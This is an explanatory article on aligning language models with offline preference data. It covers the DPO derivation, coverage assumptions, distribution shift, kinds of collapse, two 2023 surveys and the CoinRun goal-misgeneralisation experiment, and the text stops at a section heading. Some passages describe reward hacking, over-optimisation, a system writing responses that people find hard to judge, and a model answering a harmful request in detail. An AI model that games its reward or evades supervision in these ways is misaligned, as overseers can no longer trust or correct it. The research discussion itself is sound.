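# Distribution shift and model collapse when language models are aligned on offline preference data

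## What is offline preference training, and what can shift or collapse in it?

Offline preference training is a family of methods for adjusting a language model with a fixed set of comparisons. Each comparison is a pair of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked by a person or another model. Training makes the model more likely to write responses like the marked ones, and no new responses or judgements are added once it begins. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

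A fixed preference dataset contains only responses that existed when it was collected. The model changes as it trains, and after several thousand updates it may write responses quite unlike any in the dataset. Researchers call this kind of mismatch distribution shift. They also use "collapse" for several kinds of damage, some caused by the mismatch and others not. Telling these apart requires understanding how training works.

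### From a pretrained model to a reward model

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. In pretraining it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a huge corpus. For Llama 3, Meta's openly released model, that meant more than 15 trillion tokens with a vocabulary of 128,000, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Given a prompt $x$, such a model assigns a probability to any response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens one after another:

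$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}).$$

Alignment researchers call the language model being trained the "policy", a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions.

A pretrained model continues text but may not answer questions well, so developers next apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They train the model to assign high probability to good responses to given prompts. Human experts usually write these responses, but sometimes a stronger model does. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment, and the demonstrated response is a polite apology with a new deadline.

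Demonstrations are expensive to write, and they give the model no other response to compare them with. A preference pair contains two responses, with one marked as better. It might pair the polite apology with a response advising the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it, and mark the apology as better. $y_w$ denotes the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). In the standard pipeline, the SFT model generates both responses and human labellers choose between them.

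To turn such marks into a training signal, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, the reward $r^*(x, y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x, y_1) - r^*(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

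If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a score.

The model also requires a single consistent ranking behind the judgements, and a group of judges may not have one. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which one person ranks three responses C, A, B, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them A, B, C. Each person is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce: two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

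A reward model is a network $r_\phi$ that estimates the hidden scores. It is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Developers train it on a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big],$$

which falls as the chosen response's score pulls ahead of the rejected one's.

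### The RLHF objective and the KL penalty

RLHF then trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ to write responses with high scores, at a price for moving away from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen model that is usually the SFT model itself, and $\beta$ sets the price. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

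$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. Because the sum weights each response by how often the policy writes it, the penalty is much heavier for writing text that the reference model would hardly ever write than for losing variety. Suppose the reference model gives three responses A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A policy that always writes B has lost the other two responses, and its divergence is $\log(1/0.3)$, or about 1.2. A policy that always writes a response to which the reference model gives a probability of one in a million has a divergence of about 13.8.

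According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve some diversity. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). At each step, PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and raises the probability of those that did better than expected, while limiting how much any one update can change the policy.

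PPO therefore uses the reward model to score text that the model was not trained on. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) identifies two approximations on which RLHF relies. One is that a reward model can generalise from the collected data to whatever the policy samples. The other is that scores for single responses can replace judgements about pairs.

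### From that objective to the DPO loss

DPO drops both the reward model and the sampling. The derivation starts by solving the RLHF objective exactly, for any reward function $r$. Dividing by $-\beta$ and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log Z(x),$$

where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right).$$

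$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and the results rescaled to sum to one.

If the three responses from before, which the reference model writes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, then the best policy with $\beta = 1$ writes them 36%, 59% and 5% of the time. With $\beta = 10$, it stays close to the reference model, at 49%, 33% and 18%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes B, the response with the highest reward, more than 99.99% of the time.

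Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

This would be useless if anyone had to compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 128,000 there are around $10^{102}$ token sequences of length twenty alone. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. On substitution, $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both scores and cancels:

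$$p^*(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

What remains is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and fit it to the recorded pairs by maximum likelihood. Write $s_\theta$ for the score $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of a response, and number the recorded pairs from 1 to $N$. The DPO loss is then

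$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x_i, y_{w,i}) - s_\theta(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

This is the reward model's loss with $r_\phi$ replaced by $s_\theta$, which is called the implicit reward. Each update pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one. The push is large while the implicit reward ranks the two in the wrong order, and shrinks towards zero once it ranks the chosen response well ahead. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

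How much does the derivation promise? Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the best policy gives the chosen response more probability than the rejected one, and that this can fail. The failure is easy to reproduce. From the formula for $\pi^*$,

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)}{\beta}.$$

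If the reference model makes the rejected response a thousand times as likely as the chosen one, the first term on the right is about −6.9. A reward lead of 0.5 with $\beta = 0.1$ adds only 5, so the best policy still makes the rejected response almost seven times as likely. DPO's substitution into Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the log-ratios, which equals the reward lead divided by $\beta$ whichever response the policy favours. It is therefore unclear that DPO makes the hidden assumption Yang and colleagues attribute to it. They also accept that the RLHF optimum has the same wrong ranking in these cases. The result seems better read as a warning about how much both methods inherit from the reference model.

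### Where the derivation needs the data to cover every response

Coverage is how well a dataset represents the responses a given policy would produce. The algebra above applies to every possible response to a prompt, but a typical preference dataset has only two responses per prompt. The dialogue dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used had 170,000 pairs.

The proof that DPO loses no generality assumes that the reference model gives every response to every prompt a nonzero probability, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) > 0$, because the implicit reward divides by that probability. Language models normally satisfy this in theory, but in practice many of the probabilities are tiny. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for such responses.

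The last step, which replaces $\pi^*$ with $\pi_\theta$, requires a stronger assumption. The best policy $\pi^*$ is a specific distribution over all responses, but the loss evaluates $\pi_\theta$ only on the recorded pairs. If every response appeared in comparisons often enough, fitting all the comparisons correctly would determine all the reward differences, and therefore the whole policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes the condition explicit for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a close relative of DPO with a squared loss. IPO's closed-form solution requires every response to have positive probability under both the reference model and the process that samples responses for comparison.

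Real datasets fall far short of that. As a result, according to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), the DPO and IPO losses constrain the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but not each probability, so many different policies usually fit the data equally well.

Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three possible responses. The reference model outputs A and B half the time each and never outputs C. The dataset has one pair, in which A is preferred to B. A policy that always outputs A minimises the DPO loss, but so does one that outputs A 1% of the time and C the other 99%, because B has zero probability and the loss has no term for C. The RLHF optimum always outputs A, since giving C any probability would make the KL penalty infinite.

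This case violates the requirement that the reference model give every response positive probability, so it does not contradict any theorem in the DPO paper. If the reference model instead gave C a tiny probability, the DPO loss would still have no term for C, and RLHF would depend on the reward model's estimate for a response that nobody has compared with anything. Both methods therefore have to generalise beyond the compared responses. With DPO, what happens to C depends on how training on A and B affects other responses through the network's shared parameters. Coverage theorems state which responses the data must represent for a method to be guaranteed to reach the best policy.

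### Who wrote the responses, and when did anyone judge them?

Training data are on-policy if the current policy wrote the responses, and off-policy if another model, a person or an earlier version of the policy did. Training is offline if all the responses and judgements were collected before it began, and online if developers sample and judge new responses as the policy changes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep these two distinctions separate in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, but they are often merged. Raheja and Pochhi, for example, treat "online (on-policy)" and "offline (off-policy)" data as a single choice. This does little harm in the extreme cases but misdescribes most of the cases in between. If a team had a stronger outside model write new answers every week and judged them as they arrived, it would be collecting off-policy data online.

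Plain DPO is always offline, but its training responses can come from different sources, as they did in the original experiments. For film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues used their own SFT model to generate four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, then ranked them with a sentiment classifier, giving six pairs per opening. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used existing human preferences between summaries from a different, though similarly trained, SFT model. For dialogue, the responses came from a large, unidentified language model, and no SFT model was available. They therefore created a reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses, to narrow the gap between DPO's starting model and the unknown model that generated the data. Even the film-review data were on-policy only at the start, because after one update they came from an earlier version of the policy.

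Iterated DPO collects new preference data in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates responses, a judge labels them to form preference pairs, and DPO trains the policy on those pairs. The data match the policy's outputs when training begins, but less so as the policy changes during the round. Online DPO shortens each round to a single training step or a small batch, so the policy always trains on pairs it has just generated.

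PPO-style RLHF combines online and offline data. Its policy trains on responses it has just generated, which a reward model scores immediately, but the reward model itself usually learned from a fixed set of preference pairs that people judged beforehand. Song, Swamy and colleagues observe that earlier work treated PPO and DPO as equivalent because both start from the same offline preference dataset. DPO and ordinary RLHF therefore usually rely on the same human judgements, but RLHF uses the reward model to extend those judgements to the policy's new responses.

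| Method | Author of the responses in training | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a borrowed dataset | Another model or people | Before training |
| DPO on pairs from its own SFT model | The policy as it stood before the first update | Before training |
| Iterated DPO | The policy as it stood at the start of the round | Between rounds |
| Online DPO | The current policy | During training, from people, a reward model or another language model |
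| PPO-style RLHF | The current policy | During training, from a reward model that usually rests on older, fixed pairs |

Online DPO with a frozen reward model as its judge is partly online and partly offline, like RLHF. To be fully online, a pipeline has to collect new judgements on the policy's current responses and either update its reward model with them or do without a reward model.

### Shifts in responses, prompts and preferences

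*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a teaching text, lists "no distribution shift" among the assumptions of DPO. The phrase does not specify what must not shift. A preference dataset combines a distribution of prompts, a distribution of responses to each prompt, and a pattern of judgements about pairs of responses. Any of these can differ between the training data and later use.

In a response shift, the model writes responses unlike the ones people compared. Suppose raters compared short, plain recipes, but after training the assistant writes long ones with a shopping list and a nutrition table. No rater has judged recipes like these. Every training run causes some response shift, because the policy must change to learn. In RLHF, a reward model still scores the long recipes, though it was trained only on comparisons of short ones, while DPO doesn't evaluate them during training.

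In a prompt shift, users ask about things that the dataset did not contain. For example, the raters saw questions about weekday dinners, but users ask whether a dish is safe for a guest with a nut allergy. Rafailov and colleagues tested a mild version of this by giving news articles to policies trained to summarise Reddit posts. The shift comes from the users or the deployment, and would occur even if training had not changed the policy.

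In a preference shift, the prompt and the two responses stay the same, but people's preference between them changes. For example, the raters may have liked rich, elaborate recipes, while the model's users want something cheap that takes twenty minutes. This can happen without anyone changing their mind. In the three-judge case above, two out of three preferred C to A. If the judge who ranked C, A, B is replaced by a second person who ranks A, B, C, two out of three prefer A to C. A deployed model can also shift prompts or preferences by changing the people who use it, which researchers call auto-induced distribution shift.

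Sampling fresh responses to the old prompts addresses response shift, if the judge is reliable on the new text. It doesn't help with allergy questions that never appear among the prompts, or with raters whose preferences differ from the users'.

### Three things called collapse

Mode collapse is a loss of variety. The model gives a few responses nearly all the probability, so that asking the same question ten times brings back much the same answer ten times. The answer may be excellent. The formula for $\pi^*$ shows one way to get there: as $\beta$ shrinks, $\exp(r/\beta)$ magnifies small differences in reward until the top-scoring response takes everything, as B did in the worked example. Raheja and Pochhi describe the limiting case, with no KL term at all, under the name "preference collapse", because a policy that always writes the majority's favourite ignores everyone else's. (Elsewhere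 in the same survey they blame mode collapse on KL penalties that are too strong. The formula does not support that as a general account. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, which narrows the policy's range only if the reference model's range was already narrow.)

Probabilities or quality can also break down during offline training, even in a model whose answers remain varied. The DPO loss depends on the gap between two log-ratios, and the gap can widen while both probabilities fall. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses each begin with a probability of 1%. (Real responses have far lower probabilities.) If training lowers the chosen response to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.1%, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss on that pair improves from 0.69 to 0.62. The policy has become less likely to write the response that people preferred, and 1.4 percentage points have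 gone to responses outside the pair. This fall in the preferred response's probability is called likelihood displacement. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis by Fisch and colleagues of an extreme case, in which the implicit rewards head towards infinity and even preferred responses end up with almost no probability.

Whether quality suffers depends on where the displaced probability goes. If it goes to good responses that the dataset left out, the model may be no worse. Quality suffers when training continues past the point where a better score on the training signal still means better responses, which is called over-optimisation. This can also happen under RLHF, where the signal is the reward model's score.

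Recursive model collapse is the degradation of output over a series of models, each trained on text generated by the one before it. Rare and unusual material typically disappears first. The collapse can occur without preference pairs, but a single training run on one fixed dataset cannot produce it. A preference pipeline comes close to this setup when each round's policy generates the data for the next, as in iterated DPO, although a judge discards some of the generated text between rounds.

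## What do Casper et al. (2023) and Ji et al. (2023) say about offline feedback?

Two large surveys from 2023 are natural sources for the claim that offline preference training makes language models misgeneralise and collapse. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) catalogues what can go wrong in RLHF, and *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu et al., 2023) covers the whole field of alignment research. Both review other people's work, so the strength of each claim depends on the studies they cite for it.

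The claim is half right, because Casper and colleagues do say that a reward model trained on offline data will probably misgeneralise. But their evidence on collapse comes from reinforcement learning, and the main experiment in Ji and colleagues' account of misgeneralisation used an agent trained online. Ji and colleagues also cite Casper and colleagues on the difficulties of RLHF, so agreement between the two surveys shouldn't count as two separate findings.

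### Reward models trained on offline data

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into "tractable" ones, which improvements to RLHF could address, and "fundamental" ones, which would require a method other than RLHF. They call the distinction soft and describe several of their classifications as marginal.

In a passage on training a reward model and a policy together, Casper et al. (2023) write that a reward model trained on offline data is "likely to misgeneralize". If developers instead collect feedback on the policy's own samples as it trains, the reward model's errors can affect the data it learns from next, which is a form of auto-induced distribution shift. Casper et al. classify this dilemma as tractable.

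For the offline half, they cite only Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020). *Offline Reinforcement Learning* is a tutorial and review of algorithms that learn from previously collected data without gathering more. Levine, Kumar and colleagues hope to see such algorithms used in areas from healthcare to robotics. For example, an algorithm might learn a treatment policy from hospital records. The records contain the outcomes of treatments that doctors chose, so the algorithm has to estimate the outcomes of treatments they rarely or never tried. If it then recommends the treatment with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick treatments that it has overestimated.

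The same reasoning applies to a reward model. Suppose 100 unfamiliar responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The reward model will then overrate the top-scoring response by about 2.5 points on average, and a policy trained for high scores will move towards that response. Casper and colleagues make this point about RLHF, saying that training steers the policy towards responses unlike those the reward model learned from, where its scores are usually inaccurate. They again cite Levine and colleagues, this time with a 2022 study of reward model over-optimisation by Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

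This is a good argument, but the citation to Levine and colleagues supports it only by analogy. Their general tutorial on offline reinforcement learning gives a reason to expect reward models for language models to fail in this way. It doesn't measure how often they do, or how much worse they are than reward models that receive fresh judgements.

The argument also assumes a policy optimized for high reward-model scores. Plain DPO doesn't sample new responses and score them, so it can't exploit a reward model's errors in the same way. Its weakness is the one in the three-response example above, where the loss had no term for the response nobody had compared.

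Casper and colleagues say that developers usually deal with an outdated reward model by collecting new preference labels after a certain number of policy updates. Choosing that number is hard. If it is too low, developers waste information in the labels they already have, and if it is too high, the policy reaches responses on which the reward model is unreliable. Without labelled validation data for those responses, developers will struggle to notice over-optimisation as it happens. Casper and colleagues suggest tracking the KL divergence, or training several reward models and watching for disagreement between them.

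In an appendix, they justify calling the dilemma "tractable" by saying that "synchronous learning or other strategies" can mitigate it. But they also say that training the reward model and policy synchronously, with feedback on the policy's samples, is prone to auto-induced shift. Fixing the offline problem this way therefore risks causing the online one, and "tractable" seems optimistic unless the unnamed other strategies provide much of the mitigation.

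### Misgeneralisation from correct labels

Elsewhere in the survey, Casper and colleagues say that reward models can misgeneralise even when every training label is correct, and they label this problem fundamental. They cite four studies:

- Skalse and colleagues, for the point that many reward functions can fit the same feedback, even with unlimited data.
- Michaud and colleagues, for reward models that rely on unexpected and possibly accidental features of the environment.
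- Tien and colleagues, for causal confusion and poor generalisation outside the training distribution. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the same work for the point that RLHF methods often learn correlations instead of the actual causes of human feedback.
- McKinney and colleagues, for learned reward models that fail to train new agents from scratch in various settings.

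Some of the ambiguity in the first point is harmless, such as the undetermined absolute level of the scores. It is harmful when two reward functions rank the recorded pairs the same way but rank other responses differently. Suppose raters compare answers to medical questions and always choose the more accurate one, which in this dataset is also the only one in each pair that cites a journal article. A reward model that gives higher scores to answers with citations would fit every label. A policy trained against it could learn to add citations to wrong answers, even though no rater made a mistake.

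Casper and colleagues call this problem fundamental because, they argue, a finite sample can't perfectly represent a distribution with infinitely many possible outcomes, and deployment will always differ from training. They admit that the case is marginal, since better sampling can and should reduce the problem.

Neither reason depends on having a separate reward model, so this fundamental problem also applies to DPO. DPO falls outside the survey's definition of RLHF because it has no reward model. In the medical example, a DPO policy could still fit all the pairs by raising the probability of citations.

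### What Casper and colleagues say about collapse

Casper et al. (2023) list mode collapse among the problems with the policy and name reinforcement learning as a contributor. They cite four studies showing that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning reduces the diversity of a model's samples. They add that OpenAI found GPT-4 less well calibrated on question-answering after RLHF (its confidence matched its accuracy less closely), and that Santurkar and colleagues found a narrow range of political views in models fine-tuned with RLHF. They do not compare offline with online preference data in this discussion.

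Casper and colleagues say that mode collapse is "plausibly due in part" to the switch from the pretraining objective to a reinforcement learning one. Pretraining teaches a model to match the frequencies in its data, while reinforcement learning favours giving high-scoring responses a high probability. The formula for the best policy has the same effect when $\beta$ is small. DPO is derived from the same objective, so it might narrow a model's answers too. If this explanation is right, fresh data alone would not remove the collapse, because the cause would be the objective.

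Casper et al. also point out that less variety can be better. An assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes does better to say "probably" every time than to say "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth. Where variety does matter, they suggest forms of reinforcement learning that aim to match a chosen distribution, which is why they label mode collapse tractable.

In a discussion of reward hacking, Casper et al. (2023) report that language models often learn to produce nonsensical text during reinforcement learning if no KL penalty keeps them close to the original model. This is relevant to model collapse because text quality breaks down, partly due to an imperfect reward model. But the breakdown happens when training leaves out the penalty, so we can't infer from it what a fixed preference dataset does under ordinary conditions.

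The other passage links a loss of variety to online feedback. When the policy supplies the data for the reward model, features with overestimated rewards become more common in the data and features with underestimated rewards disappear. Once the policy stops producing diverse alternatives, feedback can no longer easily correct these errors. This complicates citing the survey for the claim that offline data cause a loss of variety, since its clearest account of such a process involves fresh data.

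Casper and colleagues' labels for the relevant problems, with the reasons from their appendix, are as follows:

| Problem | Label | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Training a reward model and policy together brings distribution shifts, including misgeneralisation from offline data | Tractable | Synchronous learning or other strategies can mitigate it |
| Developers must balance efficient use of labels against overfitting by the policy | Tractable | Better training methods can address it |
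| Reward models misgeneralise from correct labels | Fundamental | No finite sample represents every case, and deployment always differs from training |
| Optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Fundamental | It remains possible whenever the reward model is imperfect |
| Policies do badly in deployment although the training rewards were correct | Fundamental | The same as for reward models |
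| Reinforcement learning contributes to mode collapse | Tractable | Methods that match a chosen distribution can address it |

### How Ji and colleagues divide the problem

Ji et al. (2023) split alignment training into learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift. Research on feedback concerns how people should judge a system's behaviour, given that behaviour and the input that led to it, and how training should use the judgement. Research on distribution shift is about whether a system that is well aligned on its training inputs stays aligned when the inputs change.

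A language model's inputs are prompts, so this is mainly prompt shift. But a reward model takes both a prompt and a response as input, so a shift in the policy's responses is also an input shift for the reward model. Response shift therefore falls partly under each half of the survey's scheme.

Ji and colleagues identify two challenges within distribution shift: goal misgeneralisation and auto-induced distribution shift. Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues an unintended objective. In their example, following people's real intentions and winning their approval by any means look the same during training. If the system learned to win approval, the difference may appear only in deployment.

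They use "collapse" in yet another sense when discussing reward tampering. They describe "feedback collapse", citing Leike and colleagues, as the result of a system deliberately writing responses that people find hard to understand and judge. This is a failure of supervision, separate from mode collapse, falling probabilities and recursive model collapse.

### The CoinRun experiment

Both surveys cite an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It used CoinRun, a simple video game with automatically generated levels, in which the agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always placing the coin at the right-hand end. When they then moved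 the coin to random accessible positions, the agents still made their way competently to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

An agent heading right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate alone can be misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, testing a trained agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that moved at random either right, right and up, or right and down collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the gap of 3.63 percentage points could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The paper promotes a proprietary remedy from Armstrong's company, but the result for the standard agent doesn't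 depend on that remedy. The scores aren't directly comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

"Go right" and "go to the end wall" would both explain the agent's original behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to tell them apart. The agent passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Yet the critic, the part of the PPO system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin in the same training run. By analogy, a reward model and a DPO policy trained on the same preference pairs might generalise differently.

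Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere. But Langosco and colleagues also tested a maze game where the target was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and agents kept using its usual location as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large region. Agents could generalise well without data on every possible case, but the amount of variety they needed depended on the task, so we can't infer from these results how much variety a preference dataset needs.

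Unlike in offline preference training, the CoinRun agent had a correct reward and trained online, on 200 million steps of its own experience, so the experiment can't show that offline data cause misgeneralisation. It shows that training can go wrong even with a correct reward and fresh experience if the training situations leave the goal ambiguous. The closest equivalent for a language model is a narrow set of prompts. Online DPO would generate new responses to those prompts, but training could still fail to distinguish the intended goal from a substitute.

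Applying the concept to language models is also harder than the game suggests. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as low reward in the new setting combined with goal-directed behaviour. They treat behaviour as goal-directed if, on average,

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions that the policy produces, $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ is its probability under a mixture of policies that pursue goals, and $p_{\mathrm{dev}}$ is its probability under a mixture of policies that don't. They calculated these quantities in a small grid world, but say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments.

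Checking the reward is a simpler way to tell misgeneralisation from reward hacking. A system that hacks a flawed reward scores well on it, while one that has misgeneralised scores badly on the reward it trained for. Ji and colleagues warn that this distinction can be unclear in language models. Suppose a model gives a detailed answer to a harmful request. This looks like goal misgeneralisation if the raters' standards would give the answer a low score, but like reward hacking if the raters had an incentive to favour helpful detail and the answer therefore scores well. Plain DPO makes the check harder still because it has no separate reward model, so someone would have to collect new judgements or rely on an outside judge.

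### What the surveys could know about DPO

The DPO paper came out in May 2023, Casper and colleagues' survey in July, and the first version of Ji and colleagues' survey in October, so researchers had little time to study how DPO fails before either survey appeared.

Casper and colleagues list the DPO paper among methods that change the language-modelling objective to use feedback from a reward model, an approach they say resembles offline reinforcement learning. The resemblance is loose, because they describe offline reinforcement learning as training on demonstrations annotated with rewards, whereas DPO's data contain preferences and no rewards. The comparison can help readers find relevant theory, but learning how a DPO-trained model behaves takes experiments that train policies directly on fixed preference pairs.

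## Why can a model fit every preference pair and still answer badly?

The DPO loss constrains only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. A policy can therefore rank every recorded pair correctly while giving nearly all its probability to responses that nobody compared.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, which the reference model writes 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. The dataset compares only A with B, and raters always prefer A. P and Q are two policies that training on this dataset might produce:

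| | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B | DPO loss, $\beta = 0.1$ | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.69 | 0 |
| P | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Q | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.60 | 1.79 |

Both policies make A nine times as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss whatever the value of $\beta$. But Q answers C nine times in ten. The loss would be 0.60 whether C is an excellent answer or gibberish. More training would push the ratio above 9, but C could have almost any share of the probability at any ratio.

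The KL divergence separates the two policies. Measured with natural logarithms, it is 0.27 nats for P and 1.79 for Q. To estimate it, developers sample responses from the policy and average $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over them. Nine in ten of Q's samples are C, each with a log-ratio of $\log 9$, or about 2.2. The DPO loss evaluates Q only on A and B, which Q produces less often than the reference model does.

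RLHF includes this penalty but can still produce Q. With $\beta = 0.1$, Q is the best RLHF policy for a reward model that scores A about 0.2 points above B, and C about 0.4 points above A. That reward model fits the recorded comparisons just as well as Q does.

### The original counterexample

The toy case described earlier, in which the reference model never writes C, comes from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). If $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for A and B, the DPO loss in this case is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$. In Xu and colleagues' example, the policy writes A 10% of the time and C 90%. Zeng and colleagues replace the 10% with a free parameter $\alpha$. They allow $\alpha = 0$, but $b/a$ would then be zero divided by zero, so $\alpha$ has to be positive.

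Zeng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't use DPO when the dataset covers the possible answers poorly. Taken literally, this would rule out DPO for nearly every open-ended prompt, since the two responses in a preference pair are a tiny fraction of what a model could write.

Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can produce also minimises the DPO loss, where "PPO" means exact maximisation of the RLHF objective for a reward model that fits the data as well as possible. This holds because a policy built from a reward model through the closed-form solution has that reward model as its implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt. So if RLHF can reach a bad policy by exploiting a reward model's errors, DPO can reach it too. The counterexample completes the theorem by showing that DPO also has solutions that RLHF can't reach.

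That last step depends on the reference model giving C a probability of exactly zero. If the reference model gives every response a positive probability and the reward model can be any function, the extra solutions disappear, because any policy with positive probabilities is the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward, as Q was above. The theorem therefore doesn't show that RLHF is safer for ordinary language models. Any advantage has to come from how real reward models score responses that nobody compared.

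Xu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, using small neural networks for the policy and the reward model. They chose one correct response to each prompt and gave the networks only a limited set of preference pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some responses outside the data, but PPO with a KL penalty kept their probability low and learned the correct responses. This is some evidence that the penalty helps even when the reward model is wrong, though with only 64 combinations of prompt and response. (They also found PPO ahead of DPO on standard benchmarks.)

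### Global and partial coverage

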